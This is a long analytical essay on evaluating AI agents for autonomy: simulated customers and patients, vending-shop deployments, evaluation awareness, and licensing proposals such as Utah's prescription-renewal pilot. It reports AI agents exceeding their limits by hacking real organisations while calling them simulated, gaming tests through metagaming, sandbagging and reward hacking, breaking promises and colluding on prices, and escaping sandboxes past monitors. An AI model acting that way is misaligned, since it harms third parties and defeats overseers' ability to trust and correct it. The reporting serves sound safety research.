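Later benchmarks keep the same basic design. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer can also use tools, as someone might during a technical-support call. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers several service domains and also uses a simulated customer, with no people involved during the test.

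### 451 people in place of the simulator

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. They also had 31 language models play the same customers, using the same agent, GPT-5.2, throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators and reached 77.8% with one of them.

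In terms of failures, that is 36.4% with people and 22.2% with the most flattering simulator. A company that relied on that simulator would see about 1.6 times as many failures as it expected. (This is the most extreme of 31 results, so the typical error is smaller.)

Zhou and colleagues also scored how closely each simulator resembled people, from 0 to 100. The score averages six parts: communication style, how the customer gives out information, how they seek clarification, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds, and how the customer rates it afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When the researchers compared separate groups of people with each other, they scored 92.7, which is a more realistic target than 100.

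Several habits made the simulated customers easier to serve than real people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were three words or fewer, compared with 29% for people, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% for people. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer details that people gave only when asked. In a task about returning an air purifier, GPT-4o finished in three turns, while a person who typed fragments such as a name and postcode took eight. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, and GPT-4o was more likely to suggest another approach.

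Whether the agent succeeds about as often as it would with people is the most important of the six parts for a decision about autonomy. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each group. The rates differed from those with real people by an average of 17 percentage points when GPT-5.1 played the customer and about 10 when GPT-4o did. Rates between separate groups of people differed by about 8 points. Yet GPT-5.1 had the higher overall resemblance score, 73.5 against 71.2. A simulator can sound unlike a customer and still predict results fairly well, just as the model car with badly simulated steering still followed nearly the right path.

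The participants were playing a role and had nothing at stake. Someone who really needs a refund might explain the problem more carefully or argue for longer. The researchers also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants seemed to play their part badly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The filter may therefore have removed some messy but realistic conversations and made the gap look smaller than it is.

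### When the automatic check and the customer disagree

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency and of how smoothly the conversation went were nearly the same for conversations that passed and those that failed.

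Customers can't always tell whether an agent has done its job. A customer who reads that a refund is on its way won't know if the agent sent it to the wrong card, but the database check will show the error. However, the check can also pass an agent that did nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which such agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks, presumably because the correct response to many requests is to refuse them and leave the database unchanged. Developers need to check the database to find out what the agent did and ask customers whether it helped them.

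Simulated customers' ratings are a poor substitute for people's. As a simulated customer, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how human-like it was, and higher on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on whether it completed the task.

### Which simulator, and which customers?

A benchmark result also depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the simulator. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could therefore raise its score by nearly 9 points without changing its agent.

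The researchers then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They based a task's difficulty on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer.

| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Fourth-hardest level | 60% | 39.0% |
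| All 18 tasks | 50% | 45.2% |

The overall figures are fairly close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Some of the error on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, and Seshadri and colleagues would then have put that task in the 0% group. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, but with only three tasks per level, the exact figures don't mean much.

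The agent also succeeded less often with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (39.4% of tasks) than with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English (50.6%). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 33.4% and 52.1%, though the first group had only 22 members. The simulator's predictions were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Koopman warns about this kind of risk hot-spot.

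Simulated tests can also lead developers to fix the wrong things. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only about 25% of the human ones. In the human failures, the customer had usually misunderstood or left out something, and an agent will have to handle such mistakes in real use. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would probably spend too much time on the agent's tool use and too little on how it handles confusion.

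Zhou's and Seshadri's participants each talked to only one agent, so neither study can show whether a simulator would at least rank two agents correctly.

### Medical advice from a language model

The gap was much wider in a study where people had to interpret the model's answers and make a decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

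The researchers also gave the same problems directly to the models. They later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a language model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person using a language model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

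People who used a language model chose the right course of action about as often as those who didn't, and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out details the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many people didn't include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

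The simulated patients reproduced little of this. They chose the right action about as often as the models did alone. They also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical problem, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. A consistency measure like the one in τ-bench would have shown almost no variation in those cases.

The simulator couldn't reliably identify which problems people would find hard. Its results only weakly predicted the real results for choosing an action, and didn't predict those for naming conditions at all. Because the simulated and real results are so weakly related, using paired trials to correct the simulated average would gain very little.

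Bean and colleagues collected the human data in 2024, and current models are much more capable. But medical knowledge wasn't the main obstacle even then. Newer models would help if they asked better questions and explained their answers more clearly, and only another test with people could show whether they do.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has put language models in charge of both a simulated vending business and a real one. In the simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, about four times the leader's average.

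The real shop was in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude choose the stock, set prices and deal with customers over the office chat system, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money in the first phase. Claude sold tungsten cubes well below cost and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and made the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But it still made some strange mistakes:

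- It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids.
- After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage and without any authority to hire.
- Staff persuaded it, without evidence, that a vote had gone a certain way, and it announced that an employee was now the chief executive.

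Wall Street Journal reporters also took over a shop and tried to make it fail. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

As far as the published accounts show, these failures occurred only in the real shops. Most began with customers who joked, lied or asked for favours, and two involved laws that have little to do with vending machines. Vending-Bench 2 includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and Epoch AI says the benchmark draws on lessons from real deployments. Its builders could add an onion contract now, but they probably would not have thought of one before a customer proposed it.

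In simulation, the models have tended to be ruthless rather than too generous. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later competition between simulated shops, the models coordinated prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed.

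The simulated and real shops used different models and instructions, so we can't conclude that the simulation predicts the opposite of how a model would run a real shop. In the simulation, the model is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. The model in the real shop was originally told to make a profit by stocking popular products, according to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*. A model might also behave differently if it suspects that the shop isn't real. A fair comparison would run the same model with the same instructions in both shops.

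The real shop's record also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so part of the improvement came from a change in the customers' behavior. People had to rescue the shop from some of its mistakes, including the false chief executive, so the shopkeeper didn't earn the profits alone. The customers were also more determined to trick the shopkeeper than most vending machine customers are.

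### Can real conversations make simulators better?

A company that already runs a help desk could use its records of real conversations to make its simulated customers more lifelike. The evidence on whether this helps is limited and mixed so far, though it ought to, since many of the differences between simulated and real customers are easy to measure.

Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues in which simulators agreed more closely with human evaluations when given profiles of the users. But that study covered conversations such as maths tutoring, not tasks in which an agent changes a customer's orders.

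Telling the simulator to act more like a person can make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

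Seshadri and colleagues found that such changes make the simulator more accurate for some customers and less accurate for others. Telling it to be less polite improved its predictions for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but worsened them for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving it an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while giving it a Kenyan name and home city increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

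Specially trained models haven't solved the problem either. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that developers had trained to imitate users or behave more like people. These models scored between 46.9 and 67.2 for resemblance, well below the best general-purpose model. The study didn't test the strongest version of the idea, which would train a simulator on one company's real conversations and then check it against that company's new customers. Zhou and colleagues recommend using separate conversations to improve a simulator and to check it, but they didn't train one.

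Even that simulator would have learned how customers respond to the company's current staff or software. A new agent might ask different questions and get different reactions. Recordings of real drives have the same limit. Unusual customers are also hard to simulate. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* found that simulated patients were most reliable for groups whose members respond alike and least reliable for varied groups, where testing matters most.

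Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. For a help desk, those people could be real customers, with an employee approving each refund before the agent issues it. In medicine, where a mistake could keep someone who needs an ambulance at home, Bean and colleagues recommend starting with people who act out written scenarios and moving towards more realistic conditions only after the model succeeds at those.

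## Does an AI system behave the same when it believes the setting is simulated?

Trainee pilots always know whether they are in a simulator or an aircraft. Regulators still credit simulator hours because they expect the same habits to appear in the air. An AI agent has to infer whether a task is real from text, images and tool responses, and it can mistake a real task for a simulated one or the reverse. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested or is in a simulation.

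A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is. It may instead behave more recklessly because it thinks nobody can get hurt, which is dangerous if the setting is real. Or it may suspect a test and behave as normal, in which case the result still counts. Anthropic asks for consistent behaviour in the document of principles it uses to train its Claude models. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic allows Claude to mention that it suspects a test but encourages it to act as if the consequences may be real.

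The error can be large. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 90% of test tasks and 1% of real ones. Its measured shortcut rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, but its real rate is 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 10% ≈ 9.9%.

### Measuring suspicion

The simplest way to check whether a model believes it is being tested is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of unreleased models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of the runs in one test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning.

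Testers outside the US and Britain have seen this too. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within a few months.

Researchers can also ask the model directly, but its answer depends on how they word the question. When Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, whether its actions might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. That rose to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

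A third method uses tools that translate the model's internal activity into words or scores. Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2 used such tools on its automated behaviour tests. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model's suspicion of being tested seemed to shape a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

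The 43% and 96% figures don't conflict, because they come from different tests and the British 96% includes every run in which the model considered that the setting might be simulated, while Anthropic's 43% includes only runs in which that suspicion seemed to influence the model. Neither figure shows whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. This is cheema's main complaint about Anthropic's assessment, and it is fair, because a regulator could do little with the 43% figure without knowing the direction or size of the influence.

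### What stated suspicion shows about behaviour

During the training of its o3 model, OpenAI measured how often the model said it was in a safety test when it was being given one. The share rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training aimed at capability, although none of that training used safety tests. The researchers also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the task, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test.

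Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. Between the end of that stage and release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs in a test of whether the model would falsify a log, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, metagaming increased during training, but misbehaviour ended at about the same rate as it started. A model can also recognise a test and guess wrongly what its graders want.

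A statement such as "this looks like a test" is good evidence that the model has considered the idea, but weak evidence about what it would have done otherwise. The absence of such a statement is harder to interpret. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in the log test learned to be honest for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about the graders. Newer models can also do more thinking without writing it down. According to 凤凰网, the British institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

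Discarding every run in which the model voices suspicion may not solve the problem. In the British test, this would leave 4% of Mythos 5.2's runs. Those runs would probably involve unusual tasks, and the model might still have been suspicious in some of them without saying so.

### Real systems that the models called simulated

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Its September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

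In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic had also switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently run by security firms that examine new packages. One of those systems leaked a password, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and when the firms' scanners appeared, it took them for part of the exercise.

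Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In its September assessment, it withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its researchers had shown the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. The model could recognise evidence of real systems, but interpreted it differently once it was committed to a plan. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and uses "recklessness" for the willingness to risk harm to complete the task.

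The other models behaved differently. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a sealed copy, and broke into systems it took for other contestants' targets. It stopped when it recognised a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 never thought its target was simulated. It knew the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target.

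The internal model is therefore the best example of an agent that caused harm because it thought nothing was real. For Mythos 5, the belief may have been partly an excuse, and for Opus 4.7 it doesn't explain the attack at all. In 19% of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called the setting simulated, one tool for reading its internal activity picked up a signal that the setting was real, which hints at unspoken doubts. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false output.

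Anthropic looked for the cause in its training and found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in training runs but didn't become more common as the runs went on, which gives little support to the suspicion that years of simulated exercises had taught the models to treat everything as an exercise.

The models kept to their assigned task and never tried to hide what they had done, and Anthropic thinks such misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

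### Changing what the model believes

Researchers can test more directly whether a model's belief about its setting matters by changing that belief and observing how the model behaves. They have done this by adding a sentence to the instructions, editing the evidence the model sees, or suppressing the internal pattern associated with being in a test.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
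|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Suppressed the internal sense of being tested | 0% | 1% to 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Told it that this was a benchmark of behaviour | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Told it that this was a benchmark of behaviour | 34% | 7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Anthropic's research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the setting was real | 94.5% | 0% |

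(The tests and the definitions of misbehaviour differ, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.)

The Sonnet 4.5 result, which Longterm Wiki summarises, suggests that the model's perfect score depended partly on its suspicion that the setting was simulated. However, interfering with a model's internal activity might make it behave worse no matter what the researchers suppress. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report on a similar experiment with another model, in which random interventions had much smaller effects.

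The Fable figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. They are based on a single task designed to tempt the model into cheating. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with more safeguards. It cheated on hardly any of the author's other purpose-built traps, but it exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding benchmark. If the pattern holds up, tests that are easy to recognise would make this model look several times more honest than it is. However, the added sentence also implies that behaviour is what counts, so the drop from 34% to 7% may not be due to the belief alone.

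Mythos 5, by contrast, went outside its permitted environment just as often when there were signs that the internet was real, even though those signs raised the share of runs in which it said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when it was told explicitly that the target was a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

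Reminders also wore off quickly. When the researchers inserted a message saying which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the message came immediately before its next step, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier. Explicit permission to abandon a broken exercise worked much better for the internal research model, which then always quit within four steps of losing its original target. Agent developers might improve safety more by giving the model an easy way to stop than by adding another warning.

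All of these experiments leave the model in an artificial setting. The edited transcripts also start partway through an incident, so the model may simply be continuing what it was already doing.

Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. The test therefore can't show whether they would have held back on the real internet or convinced themselves that it was simulated too.

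### More realistic tests

Testers can try to remove the clues that a setting is simulated. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to make data and tool responses realistic, because inconsistencies can give a test away. This should help with simple mistakes, such as a fictional company whose website has only one page. But models are getting better at spotting such clues, and testers never know which ones remain.

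Full realism can also hurt people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that gave agents real internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before it resumed most of its work. A car tester can put a dummy on a pulley in front of a real car because the car's software doesn't check whether the pedestrian is a dummy, but a language model may well do so.

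### Tests built from real usage

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by starting from real conversations, a method Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how well the simulation predicted the model's behaviour.

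In a test on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, awareness of being tested was about as common as in real use and much rarer than in traditional tests. This is expected because almost everything the model reads came from a real user.

The predictions were fairly good. In 13 comparisons where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times. A traditional test, made of prompts that earlier models had failed on, was right 7 times. Assuming that nothing would change from the previous model was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the new method was closer to the real rate than this baseline in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall, though it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially.

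Williams and colleagues also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted it would turn up in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product, such as tools that responded differently. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

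The question matters a great deal for agents. A tester can regenerate a chat reply without consequences but can't let an agent send a real email again, and the agent's next step may depend on what is in a mailbox or a database. Someone therefore has to simulate the tools, which brings back the sim-to-real gap and perhaps clues that the setting is simulated. The researchers report promising results with simulated tools, even for agents used inside OpenAI.

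The method has other limits as a basis for granting more autonomy. It checks only the next reply, so it can miss trouble that builds up over many steps, as happened in the Anthropic incidents, where each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. The main study left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. It could detect a new kind of misbehaviour only at rates of about 3 in 100,000 or higher, which is far too high a threshold for a disaster that happens once in a million tasks. The conversations also come from a system with its existing level of autonomy. If users had to approve every payment, the records contain few situations in which an agent made a bad payment and had to deal with the consequences.

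The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found the predictions less accurate but still informative. A regulator or other outsider could therefore do a rough check without access to a company's private records.

### Comparing tests with monitored use

The remaining check is to compare the system's behavior in real use with its behavior in tests. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, and in about 0.01% in a sample of its staff's conversations with a coding agent. These rates are far lower than those in safety tests, but they count only metagaming that shows in what the models wrote, and most real requests contain little that would prompt a model to reason about graders.

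Monitoring can fail as well. In the British institute's December tests, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what software can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all the model's runs, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

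Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always help, because a monitor can accept the model's mistaken belief. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, one that relied on written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

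If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, a good record under monitoring also has the same weakness as a good test result. OpenAI's researchers worry about this in particular because such a model might misbehave whenever it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody will check. A company that plans to remove human approval could first vary how visible the monitoring is to the agent, while still logging every action and being able to block it. If the agent misbehaves more when it sees fewer signs of oversight, its supervised record is a poor guide to how it will act without supervision.

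## What should a licence for autonomous operation require?

A licence lets its holder work with less supervision within stated limits, and the authority that issued it can take it away. Licensing bodies designed this arrangement for people. AI agents differ from people in several ways, each of which calls for a rule that a pilot's or nurse's licence doesn't need.

### How a machine differs from a licensed person

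A licence should cap the total number of actions by all copies of an AI agent together and require that the operator be able to stop them within a set time, because every copy has the same faults. Suppose a fault affects one refund in 2,000. A clerk who handles 50 refunds a day would run into it about every 40 working days, but a fleet of copies that handles a million a day would get 500 refunds wrong on the first day.

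The record of one AI system is evidence about all its identical copies, so many copies working at once can build a shared record quickly. But a thousand cases from one afternoon may share the same unusual conditions, so the record should also cover a minimum period.

An AI agent can change overnight in ways a surgeon can't, so its licence should name the model version, instructions, tools and data access, and require new evidence when any of them changes. California's list of changes that require new test miles, by contrast, leaves out software.

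A new version can be assessed without repeating the whole evaluation. Suppose a company replays 10,000 past refund requests through the old and new versions, and they decide differently in 200. Reviewers need to judge only those 200, because their earlier verdicts still apply to the rest. If the new version is better in 30 and worse in 10, its error rate across all 10,000 requests is 0.2 percentage points lower. Reviewers should still look at the 10, in case they share a cause. Replay works less well for conversations, where the new version may ask different questions.

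Because developers can tune an agent to its simulator, the examiner should write scenarios the developer hasn't seen, retire them after use, and repeat some of them with real people.

Developers can also retest software far more often than a trainee can retake a test. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who tests 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The licence should require the developer to report every attempt, and to fix the number of cases and the pass mark before starting. Because software can be tested so often, the examiner can ask for thousands of trials, whereas a pilot might fly one check.

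Finally, patients can sue a doctor, and a medical board can end the doctor's career. Neither threat means much to an AI agent, so a licence has to name a company that is liable for what the agent does.

### Certificates that cap an agent's autonomy

The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose already include some of these rules. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which uses evidence to argue that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. A change to the model, prompts, tools or setting could invalidate the certificate, although the body could handle minor updates faster.

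The certificate would cover how much the agent involves its user, not whether it does the job safely. An agent could keep to level 4, asking for approval only where it should, and still propose bad refunds. Feng and colleagues suggest that an autonomy case could form part of a safety case, and a licence would need both.

They also propose finding the right level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user starts to approve or reject its actions, then gives advice, and so on until it succeeds often enough. The help it needed determines its level. The result depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If that rate is 90%, an agent that fails one task in ten would qualify for level 5, where nobody checks its work. The standby user can also be another AI model, which would bring back the problems of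 simulated customers.

### Proposals to license medical AI like doctors

The comparison with human licences has gone furthest in medicine. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that an AI prescriber should have to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, who train and take tests for years before practising.

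Utah's AI office is considering a version of this. *Healthcare AI*, its slide deck for the state's medical board, lists "physician licensure" as one of four possible long-term models. Under that model, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would then enforce the rules for as long as the AI practised.

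A residency is a good model for the middle of the process, because residents treat real patients while someone more experienced is responsible. The exam before residency is harder to copy, because it samples a small part of what a doctor knows, and examiners infer the rest from experience with other people who passed. That inference is weaker for a language model, which can name the right condition when researchers give it the facts and still fail to get those facts from a patient. The FDA's part also looks doubtful for now. The agency told Perrone that it hadn't authorised any AI chatbots, and it has indicated it will take a hands-off approach.

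### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah has meanwhile let a company start without a licence. A chatbot from the health technology company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in January 2026 under a state programme that can waive rules for AI companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Both sides signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension.

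A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, but it can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

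Doctors review less as the pilot proceeds. The last column uses the rule of three and assumes one request per patient.

| Phase | What doctors review | Harmful error rate that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every decision for the first 250 patients, before the pharmacy gets the prescription | Above 1.2% |
| Two | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | Above 0.24%, counting both phases |
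| Three | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of renewals |

These figures are even weaker evidence about particular drugs. With 250 patients and 190 drugs, there are on average 1.3 patients per drug, and some drugs probably have none. Alan Smith, who heads the state's medical licensing board, told Perrone that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A clean record mostly on allergy tablets and blood pressure pills would be little evidence of safety with blood thinners.

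The sampling in phase three could also be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the AI renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Doctors who check a random 5% would see a dangerous renewal about once every ten months, and by then the AI would have issued about 20 of them.

The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no standard to reach, much like the 25-hour rule for new jet pilots. The state can end the pilot programme at any time for any reason, but the agreement doesn't specify a result that would send the AI back to an earlier phase.

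There was little evidence before the launch. Doctronic's proposal cites a study by its own staff of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) called the evidence limited, and Bressman said that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The lack of evidence will matter more in phase two than in phase one, when a doctor checks every renewal.

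### What agreement with doctors can show

In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information first, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them for clinical reasons.

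The 97% figure is lenient because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected. That review could overturn objections to the AI's decisions, but it could not catch a bad renewal that the first doctor had missed. A fairer check would give a second doctor a random sample of all cases, without the first doctor's verdicts.

High agreement can also arise partly by chance when most requests are fine. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that every case the AI didn't renew was a clinical referral, and that "too cautious" means the doctor would have renewed. The AI and the doctors then agreed in about 85% of cases (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%). Both would have renewed roughly three-quarters of the prescriptions, so two reviewers who decided at random in those proportions would agree about 61% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with a score that is 0 for chance agreement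 and 1 for perfect agreement:

(85 − 61) / (100 − 61) ≈ 0.6

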